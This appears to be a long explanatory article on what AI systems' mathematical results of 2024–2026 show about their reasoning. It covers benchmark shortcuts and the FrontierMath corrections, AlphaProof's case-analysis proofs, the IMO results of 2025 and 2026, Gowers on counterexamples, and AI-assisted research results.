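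Grok 4 also answered 3 in several of its ten runs, and it did describe Turbo's third attempt. Turbo would zigzag between two neighbouring columns, going around each monster in turn. This works if the monsters are at least two rows apart. But suppose the left column's monster is in row 10 and the right column's is in row 11. Turbo can switch to the right column in row 9 and step down to row 10, but then he has a monster below him and another to his left. If all the monsters lie on one long diagonal, every pair of neighbouring columns has its monsters in adjacent rows like this.

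Deep Think's other common answer, also given four times, was 2022. Turbo first walks down the 2021 middle columns. If he meets a monster in every one of them, the last monster must be in the first or last column, and he knows its row. He can then cross that row safely somewhere in the middle on attempt 2022. This improves on trying all 2023 columns, though Deep Think did not prove that it works. A benchmark that grades only final answers would give this plan no credit, even though it is sounder than the broken plan that would receive full credit.

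The number 3 may have come from memory, since the problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended. It may also have come from the faulty plan, which takes two attempts to find the monsters and one to get past them. Graded only on its final answers, Deep Think would score 40% on this problem, even though it produced no valid solutions.

Another problem from the same olympiad gives a milder example. The task is to find the smallest c such that, for every function f of a certain kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The correct answer is 2. Deep Think answered 1 in nine of its ten attempts. In the tenth, it found a function showing that c must be at least 2. It had no proof that 2 is always enough, so it stated a slightly different result and wrote that it could only assume the conclusion followed. Finding the function was progress, but a benchmark that checks only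 the final answer would have given the attempt full credit.

The first successes on FrontierMath's top tier were similar. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, models had solved only three of the tier's problems when it launched in July 2025, and their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified.

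### What problem writers can block

The simplest defence against guessing is to require a large answer. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on the AIME, but almost no chance if the answer has 20 digits. FrontierMath's format suits such answers because the solver submits a Python function that returns an integer, an exact symbolic expression or another object.

A solver can still guess a large answer by extrapolating from small cases, as with the 39-digit answer to the enlarged version of the AIME triples problem. A problem writer also has to make sure that small cases are too hard to compute or don't reveal the rule. FrontierMath's organisers rejected problems that looked guessable in this way. Epoch AI notes that its stack-sorting example is more straightforward than the problems it normally aims for.

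Limits on computation can also make brute-force solutions harder. In Epoch AI's standard test, a model can run Python, but each run stops after 30 seconds and keeps no variables from earlier runs. The whole attempt ends after a million tokens. These limits rule out a search that needs weeks of computing, though a model can still explore many small cases in separate runs.

Recall is much harder to prevent than guessing. A reviewer can test whether an answer is guessable by trying to guess it, but nobody can check that no paper, thesis or set of slides contains a useful result. FrontierMath's rules also allow web search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that this is acceptable because the problems are private and models may consult mathematics papers. Banning search would not remove what a model had learned in training, and work published after a problem is written can make it easier.

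A model could also have seen the problems themselves. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the 2026 revision, had 28 of the 48 private top-tier problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had remembered leaked answers, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. On the lower tiers, however, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so these results don't clearly show that leaked answers helped the models.

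### FrontierMath's errors and its current scores

The shortcuts are a reason to doubt some correct answers, and in 2026 many of FrontierMath's official answers and problem statements also came into doubt. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to henry, and Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May, Epoch AI wrote in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

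The corrected version came out on June 12, 2026, and addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |

A wrong official answer is worse than a guessable one, because only a model that makes the author's mistake gets credit. It also lowers the highest score a good solver can expect. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original Tiers 1–3. If valid reasoning could not earn credit on a third of those problems, and the model got credit for none of them, it solved about three quarters of the others.

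Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. The figures for the corrected version of Tier 4 come from OpenAI and date from September 2026:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Original | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% |
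| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing. 97.6% is 40 of those 41. Some of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and the later models comes from the corrections, but most of it probably reflects better models, since only 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal.

GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own, as henry reports. Pantone compared the solution with the one he had in mind, which gives better evidence than the score does that a model can now follow the intended approach on a very hard problem. But his comparison covers only one problem, and the other correct answers could have come from any mixture of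 ideas, calculation and recall.

Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), removes some of these routes. It accepts only complete proofs in Lean, so a guessed formula earns nothing, and the problems had no known solutions for a model to remember when the researchers chose them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Much of the gap between this score and its 97.6% on Tier 4 must come from the greater difficulty of open problems, so the gap can't be used to estimate how often Astra took shortcuts on Tier 4.

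## Long calculation in olympiad proofs, 2024 to 2026

A grader who reads the whole proof gives almost no credit for a lucky guess, so the broken plan for Turbo the snail would earn at most a point. But a long case analysis that covers every case correctly is a proof and earns full marks, even if the solver never found the idea that makes the cases unnecessary. Someone therefore has to read a system's proof to find out how it solved an olympiad problem.

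### AlphaProof and a problem about functions

Two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three, including Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. Problem 6 is rated 40 on Evan Chen's MOHS scale.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. A neural network takes the current state of the proof and suggests tactics, short commands that advance it, and a tree search explores the most promising ones. The network learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. For the hardest problems, the system also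 generates variants and trains on them, which took days at the 2024 IMO.

Evan Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the statement of Problem 6. A function f takes rational numbers to rational numbers, and for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task, which Deep Think also attempted, is to find how many different values s(x) = f(x) + f(−x) can take at most.

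According to Epoch AI, people solve the problem by proving one general property of f after another, starting with the fact that f never takes the same value twice. A proof of that kind can go as follows:

1. Setting y = x makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x).
2. Suppose f(a) = f(b) = t. Step 1 gives f(a + t) = a + t and f(b + t) = b + t. The condition for a and b says that f(a + t) = b + t or f(b + t) = a + t, and both lead to a = b. So f never repeats a value.
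3. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0 by step 2.
4. Set y = −f(x). The first equation becomes 0 = x + f(−f(x)). The second becomes f(x + f(−f(x))) = 0, and step 2 turns that into the same statement. So f(−f(x)) = −x.
5. Apply the condition to x + y and −f(y). With step 4, it says that f(x + y) − f(y) is either f(x) or −f(−x). So f(x) + f(y) − f(x + y) is either 0 or s(x). Swapping x and y shows that it is also either 0 or s(y).

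Suppose that s(x) and s(y) are distinct and nonzero. By step 5, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and the same holds for −x and −y, so s(x + y) = s(x) + s(y). Step 5 also applies to x + y and −y, whose sum is x. The expression f(x + y) + f(−y) − f(x) equals s(y), which is not 0, so it must equal s(x + y). That makes s(x) = 0, a contradiction. Hence s takes at most one nonzero value. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down, satisfies the condition and gives s = 0 at whole numbers and −2 elsewhere, so the answer is 2.

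AlphaProof found the answer 2 itself, but its proof applies the condition repeatedly instead of building up properties like these. Epoch AI describes the proof as roughly a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. Each application offers two alternatives, so ten applications can leave up to 1,024 combinations. In steps 2 and 4 above, however, both alternatives lead to the same fact, which the rest of that proof can use without returning to the cases. None of the seven solutions to Problem 6 in the IMO organisers' guide for graders looks like AlphaProof's.

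The system's reward may have encouraged this style. Hubert and colleagues subtract one point for every tactic, which favours short proofs, but when a proof splits into cases, only the longest case counts. A tactic that creates 50 cases, each needing ten more tactics, loses 11 points, whereas it would lose 501 if every tactic counted. Extra cases therefore don't lower the score if they are no longer than the longest existing one, though the search still has to solve each of them.

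More computing helped on other problems. Raising the search time from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's chips, a factor of 360, increased the share of past IMO problems solved by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points. This training teaches the network which steps suit the problem, rather than only enlarging the search, so AlphaProof's solution was not blind enumeration.

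In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Google's Eric Wieser (2024) announced the company's IMO proofs to other Lean users, who found them very strange. The proof of Problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, but the whole argument is in the base case and the other case is trivial. The induction is useless but doesn't invalidate the proof, and one Lean user thought a human contestant would probably still get full marks for such a proof.

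AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, one about Turbo the snail and one about a sequence in which each term counts how often the previous term has appeared. Epoch AI's explanation is that neither can be solved by long, routine calculation and that both require understanding some deeper structure. As Wieser pointed out in the thread, simulating a game can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless the simulation covers everything the opponent might do. The monsters in the Turbo problem can be arranged in 2023! ways, a number with over 5,800 digits.

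Another participant's explanation was that combinatorics problems and their solutions are hard to write in Lean, even for people. Either obstacle could explain AlphaProof's failures. Language models that write ordinary prose don't face the difficulty of writing in Lean.

### The gold medals of 2025

At the 2025 IMO, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 by solving the same five problems. The IMO confirmed Google's result, and its president said that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's model worked in ordinary language within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours per session. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google had also given it solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports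 that OpenAI ran its own test without tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs.

In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham went through the problems one by one:

| Problem | MOHS | Field | For people | The models' proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight settles it | Much algebra in place of the geometry |
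| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A grind | A grind |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious approach works | The same approach |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with many cases | The same approach |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious approach works | The same approach |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Very hard, with a long solution | No correct answer |

The five solved problems are rated 25 or below, and the unsolved one is rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the results could not show whether the models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 on that year's USAMO. Burnham concluded that the real progress was in reliability, since each model had a single submission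 and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Problem 3 shows what he means by an obvious approach. For all positive integers a and b, f(a) must divide bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. Trying primes next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides some value f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible, so every value of f is a power of 2. OpenAI's model wrote this argument in clipped sentences, but the logic is the same as in Chen's solution.

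### The sunny lines problem in two styles

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, which Chen considers much harder.

The points (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points on each side. A set of n different lines must cover all of these points. A line is sunny if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. How many of the n lines can be sunny?

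*Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) proves by counting that for n ≥ 4, one of the n lines must run along a side. The border contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. Without a line along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n border points, which is fewer than 3n − 3 when n > 3.

Chen then reduces the problem to n = 3 in one sentence, saying that "by induction we may repeatedly delete a [side] line", which doesn't change the number of sunny lines. Chen expects the reader to see that a triangle without one of its sides is a smaller triangle of the same shape. Checking the six points for n = 3 gives 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines, and adding side lines back gives the same answers for every larger n.

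The models' proofs spend paragraphs of algebra on this reduction. In coordinates, it has three cases:

- **The line x = 1.** The remaining points have a ≥ 2. Put a′ = a − 1. Then a′ and b are positive and a′ + b ≤ n, which describes the triangle of size n − 1. A line px + qy = r becomes px′ + qy = r − p. Its slope is the same, so it is sunny exactly when it was before.
- **The line y = 1.** The same calculation works with b′ = b − 1.
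- **The line x + y = n + 1.** The remaining points already satisfy a + b ≤ n, and nothing needs to move.

None of this is difficult, and it proves the same thing as Chen's sentence. Burnham suspects that the models can't use spatial intuition to see the smaller triangle, and that they needed more thinking time to find an algebraic way around it. The proofs support the first suspicion better than the second, because a model may also write out algebra to satisfy a strict grader.

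### The tiling problem that no model solved

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 board so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the squares on a diagonal uncovered takes 2 × 2024 = 4,048 tiles, and on boards with sides of 2 and 3, the matching formula 2(n − 1) is right. It fails at n = 4, where five tiles are enough instead of six:

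```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square. A larger version of this pattern covers the 2025 × 2025 board with 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3 = 2,112 tiles, which is the correct answer. The solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer.

MathArena's marking scheme gave one point for a construction that reaches the right number. No AI system received that point, so Burnham infers that none found the answer, let alone a proof. He thought the problem required a lot of abstraction, creativity and depth at once, and would have preferred a similar but somewhat easier problem.

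### What recognising Gabriel graphs leaves to prove

Before the 2025 IMO, Burnham warned that a contest problem might be solvable with obscure background knowledge. His example was the USAMO problem about roads between infinitely many cities. Several models recognised its connection with Gabriel graphs but still failed. A Gabriel graph joins two cities A and B when the circle with diameter AB contains no other city. Someone who knows this rule does not have to invent one, but must still prove two things.

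The first is that roads never cross. If roads AB and CD crossed, the four cities would form a quadrilateral with at least one angle of 90° or more. The city at that corner would lie inside or on the circle whose diameter is the road between its two neighbours, so that road would not exist.

The second is that every city can be reached from every other. If there are finitely many cities and some pair has no route, let A and B be the closest such pair. No road joins them, so some city C lies in their circle, and AC and CB are both shorter than AB. One of those pairs has no route either, which contradicts the choice of A and B. This argument doesn't cover infinitely many cities, because the distances could keep shrinking towards a limit and there may be no closest pair.

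The requirement that the cities be more than one unit apart resolves the difficulty. Since C lies in the circle, AC² + CB² ≤ AB², so AC² and CB² are both smaller than AB² − 1. Each move to a closer unconnected pair therefore reduces the squared distance by more than 1, so the process must end. Grok 4 Heavy's flawed proof showed that a model can recall the main construction without giving a valid argument.

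### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, several AI systems solved all six problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also did, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

| System | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The IMO's official graders |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Huawei announced the score |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three AI models, and human experts for six proofs |
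| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI | 42 each | An investor, Deedy Das, reported his own test |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Blind graders in a test by the software company Cline |

Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) attributes the score to a branch of the model running inside specially built software, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The result therefore took more computation than the journalist Richard Chen (2026) suggests in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, where he describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family.

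Claude Opus 5 worked without tools or surrounding software. According to Anthropic's system card, it wrote four independent solutions to each problem, with up to 256,000 tokens for each. Three models judged the 24 solutions against a rubric, and all three accepted every solution. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The model's training data ends in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it could not have memorised the solutions.

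The human check of six proofs could miss a moderate error rate. If one proof in ten had a flaw, all six would still pass 53% of the time. All 24 proofs in the AI-judged sample would pass only 8% of the time, so that sample is stronger evidence, provided the judges are reliable. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded USAMO proofs too generously in MathArena's test, but this does little harm because either of the other two judges can reject a solution.

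An IMO gold medal required 29 points in 2026, down from 35 in 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the 2026 threshold for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Gold now takes very little computing, but 29 points is only one point more than four complete solutions earn, so a system can win gold without fully solving either of the two hardest problems.

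AI systems were still producing long proofs at the end of 2025. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), by the company Axiom, reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam Competition in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Its proof of one problem has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. Lean proofs include details that people leave out, so the length alone doesn't show that an idea was missing. But in a thread about the results, Axiom wrote "No elegant picture, just raw case analysis", and said that AI did not yet introduce definitions or choose the abstraction that makes a problem easy.

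### What the 2026 problems asked for

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the 2026 AI proofs with human ones, but the solutions collected in Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) show what kind of work the problems involve.

In Problem 3, Liu marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Liu can guarantee a total length of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) and no more.

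A plausible strategy for Xiang is to take the two longest pieces and either halve the longest or cut from it a copy of the second longest. Either way, this creates two equal pieces, which the players will share evenly. Xiang sets them aside and repeats the procedure. Chen lists this as a common failed approach. Suppose the stick has length 31 and Liu's four marks leave pieces of

12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09

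Xiang should be able to keep Liu's lead to at most 1, but all sixteen ways of carrying out the procedure leave a lead of at least 1.01.

The working strategy is to consider groups of pieces. Here three pieces total 6.42 + 4.34 + 2.09 = 12.85, only 0.05 more than the longest piece. Xiang cuts the longest piece into 6.42, 4.34 and 2.04, trims the 2.09 to 2.04, and halves the 5.35. These four marks leave equal pairs and one sliver of 0.05, so Liu leads by 0.05.

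Two such groups always exist. Liu's n + 1 pieces form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. If the stick has length 1, each group's total length is between 0 and 1. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), and removing any pieces the two groups share doesn't change the difference. To prove that Liu can do this well, the solver divides the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. Chen notes that one induction for this part works only if the solver first generalises the claim to every division.

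A computer could search for good cuts on any particular stick, but a proof for every n requires a general argument. Problem 3 is therefore better evidence of conceptual ability than the five problems solved in 2025. A model might still have found the groups by testing small cases, or recalled a similar argument about sums of subsets.

Problem 6 has no final answer to guess. A sequence starts with a whole number greater than 1, and each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a prime factor with every earlier term. Contestants must prove that the pattern of gaps repeats. From 15, the sequence continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, and contains every number from 15 onwards that is divisible by 6, 10 or 15, and no others. A program can find this pattern quickly. Proving the result for every starting number requires seeing that large primes never matter. If a term has a large prime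 factor, replacing that factor with powers of a small prime leads to an earlier term that already imposes the same restriction. Some marking coordinators tried to prove a more abstract version that ignores the size of the numbers, but that version is false.

Calculation also has a place in the human solutions. Problem 5 asks for every function f on the positive real numbers with

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

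Substituting x = f(y) makes both ends equal to f(y), so f(f(y)) + y = 2f(y), and the numbers y, f(y), f(f(y)), … rise in equal steps. Chen's first solution compares these steps for different starting points. His second solution isolates f(y) by what he calls "direct brute-force calculation", shows that f has slope 1 everywhere and concludes that f(x) = x + c. If a model had written the second proof, a reader might have taken it as a sign that the model lacked the idea in the first.

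### Burnham's forecasts

Burnham had published forecasts shortly before the 2025 IMO:

| Forecast | Chance | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases a result | 70% | Google's result came from Gemini instead |
| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | No result to judge |
| A language model solves at least three problems | 60% | Two models solved five |
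| A language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Two models solved Problem 3 |

Taken literally, the last forecast was poor, because he gave the event one chance in twenty and it happened. But he had expected Problem 3 to be hard, as it usually is, and in 2025 it was rated only 25. He was more accurate about what a medal would mean, having warned that a system could win gold on problems that needed little creativity. However, he expected that system to be AlphaProof, and he underestimated how soon language models would write reliable proofs.

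He wrote "Maybe next year" about creative solutions and the hardest problems. The perfect scores of 2026 include Problems 3 and 6, so models did solve the hardest problems that year. Whether the solutions were creative depends on the proofs. The stick problem would be a good place to start, since a grader could check whether a model compared groups of pieces or used a longer argument.

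## Research problems solved by AI in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, and a model may have learned from hundreds of similar problems. Using open problems prevents a model from copying a known solution, but solving one doesn't necessarily require a new idea. A system can also succeed through a long calculation, a method borrowed from another field or a very large number of attempts, and the results of 2026 include examples of each.

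### Problems that only look open, and failures nobody reports

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them so obscure that a solution can go unnoticed. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a solution to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Finding it required a good literature search but no new mathematics.

Selection is harder to correct for. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says models are very good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit", and warns of "a big sea of unreported failures". If one open problem in a hundred has an easy solution that everyone has overlooked, a system that can find only easy solutions would solve about 50 problems out of 5,000, and its makers could announce those 50 without mentioning the failures. Epoch AI chose its 68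 open Erdős problems before any system tried them, so GPT-6 Astra's failures can be counted along with its two solutions.

First Proof also fixes its problems in advance. Joseph Howlett explains in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* that eleven mathematicians set it up because nobody had a good sense of how well models handled real research problems. The models had improved a lot within a few months, but they also hallucinated often. For the first round, the mathematicians took ten questions from their own work that they had answered but not yet published. These questions aren't strictly open, but a model can't look up the answers, and the mathematicians can compare its proofs with their own.

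Some experts saw that round as a pivotal moment, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. For the second round, which thirty reviewers graded, the team required access and transparency from every company that wanted to take part.

On one First Proof problem, a model completed a strategy that the authors had already thought of but found too tedious to carry out. Scoring this as a solved research problem would suggest conceptual success, although the difficulty the model overcame was computational. Research mathematicians often look for a new idea because the obvious approach is too long, and a solver that can carry out long arguments needs fewer such ideas.

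### Gowers on examples and counterexamples

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A few days later, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. He did not think this made the results less impressive, but he wanted to know what it implied about the models.

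A proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object for which a general claim fails. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes the second task as needing one object "and permission to keep guessing until you have it". That would suit a fast machine, but Gowers found that "counterexample" is hard to define. He compares two theorems:

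- **Vinogradov.** There is a number N such that, for every odd n from N onwards, there are three primes that add up to n.
- **Gluskin.** There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every dimension n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) whose distance from each other is at least cn.

Vinogradov's theorem and Gluskin's theorem both have the form "there is … such that for every … there are …". Formally, Vinogradov's N is a counterexample to the claim that infinitely many odd numbers aren't sums of three primes. Mathematicians don't usually think of it that way, though they would call Gluskin's spaces an example. The hard part of Vinogradov's theorem is making the primes add up to the given n. In Gluskin's theorem, getting the dimension right is trivial, and the hard part is finding two spaces that differ so much. Gluskin chose spaces at random and proved that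 the choice almost always works. So whether a result counts as an example depends on which part of it is hard to prove, and that can't be determined from its logical form.

Difficulty also depends on what people expected. One of OpenAI's ten results concerns the multicolour Ramsey number. If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, this is the smallest number of points for which some triangle must have all its sides in one colour. Showing that the number is large requires colouring the lines between many points without creating such a triangle. An easy way is to give 2ᵏ points different labels of k binary digits and colour each line by the first digit in which its ends differ. In a one-coloured triangle, the three points would all have to differ in the same digit, which is impossible because a binary digit has only two values.

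Base-5 digits do better. The five values form a ring, and each digit uses two colours, one for neighbouring values and the other for the rest. No three values are all neighbours of one another or all non-neighbours, so k colours can handle about 5^(k/2) points, or 2.24ᵏ. OpenAI's result is that the Ramsey number eventually outgrows cᵏ for every constant c. People who believed in an exponential bound would call this a counterexample, but Gowers had weakly expected it and had once worked on the problem in that direction himself.

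Gowers therefore doubts that models have a special affinity for existence statements. Models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, and these more obvious strengths could explain the pattern. Of the eight ways he lists to find examples, he thinks these strengths would help most with trying standard examples, choosing at random, choosing a generic object, and building an object piece by piece to satisfy a list of easy conditions. Other ways require judging whether an approach is making progress. For example, a mathematician may leave most details of an object open until the proof determines them, try to prove the opposite and study why that fails, or diagnose a bad guess and repair it.

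Gowers calls this judgement "nose", and it matters most when a proof has many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step offers ten plausible options and that 10,000 agents can each test one complete path a minute. They would need about 17 hours to try every path for a seven-step proof and about 190 years for a twelve-step one. A mathematician who can narrow each choice to two options has only 4,096 paths to consider for the twelve-step proof.

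His evidence that models lacked nose in August was informal. GPT-5.6 Pro often gave him approaches that seemed less promising on reflection, or a claimed reduction of his question to a narrower one, which "sounds very promising until it has happened five times". He also noticed that experts were at first amazed by an AI solution, then decided that a person would have found it with a suitable hint. Hindsight may explain part of that reaction. The olympiad rater who compared ratings with Evan Chen also rated problems they had already solved as less difficult.

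Gowers points out that an experiment would be difficult because an apparently deep idea may come from a paper in the training data. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models shielded from some of the literature. Without an experiment, he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose in an n-dimensional grid, with three values for each coordinate, so that no three lie on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). The solution lowered the upper bound from 3ⁿ divided by a power of n to below 2.76ⁿ, using a short argument of a kind that Gowers had never thought of trying. Such a method should be hard to find by accident and should seem natural once understood.

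### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is the clearest case of a result that is hard to find and easy to check. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as

u = x + y², v = y + (x + y²)²

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. For two variables, it is (∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x). Here it equals

1 × (1 + 4y(x + y²)) − 2y × 2(x + y²) = 1

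The map therefore preserves area everywhere, and its inverse is also polynomial, given by y = v − u² and x = u − (v − u²)². The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero.

A counterexample needs only two checks. The first is to expand the determinant and confirm that everything except a constant cancels. The second is to evaluate the map at two different points and confirm that the outputs are the same, which means the map has no inverse.

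The conjecture has a simple counterexample in arithmetic that keeps only remainders on division by 3. The one-variable map f(x) = x − x³ has derivative 1 − 3x², which equals 1 because 3 counts as 0. But f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0 and f(2) = −6, which also counts as 0, so the map sends all three points to 0. With ordinary numbers the derivative is not constant, so this counterexample does not work.

Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to 6, have 252 coefficients in total. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3²⁵² candidate maps, or about 2³⁹⁹. A million processors that each tested a million maps a second would test about 2⁶⁵ in a year. Unless counterexamples are extremely common, the search has to start from a small, well-chosen family.

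According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), the AI seems to have combined a kind of intuition from its training with extensive computational search. The size of the search space supports this, because computation alone could hardly have been enough. But the two checks would confirm a lucky find just as well as the product of a deep theory, so the counterexample itself cannot show how much intuition and how much search went into finding it.

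### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. Because it concerns every such zero, no single object could prove it. An equivalent version uses prime numbers. Each power of a prime p has weight log p, so 2, 4 and 8 all have weight log 2, and all other numbers have weight 0. The weights up to x add up to roughly x. For x = 100, the total is about 94.0. In this version, the difference between the total and x never exceeds a constant times √x (log x)². The two versions are equivalent because a zero with real part β causes waves of size about x^β in that difference.

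Claude had already tried once to settle the hypothesis, at Anthropic's request, and failed, though it produced a weaker result about the zeta function along the way. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, it tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 subordinate agents to check its approaches, while the people in charge offered little more than encouragement.

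On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from closer collaboration with Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two quite different ideas in a toy setting, one of them already new, and guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

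The argument derives from a method by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave an elementary proof of a version of the hypothesis for certain curves over finite number systems. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated root at each solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, where a root of multiplicity m counts m times. If a nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 has a root of multiplicity 20 at every solution, the equation has at most 1,000/20 = 50 solutions. The hard part is constructing a polynomial with high multiplicity at the solutions and low degree.

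A root is repeated when the derivative is also zero there, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with theta lifts, an established tool that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining about √X lifts for a prime sum of length X, so a sum with a million terms would need about a thousand. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions.

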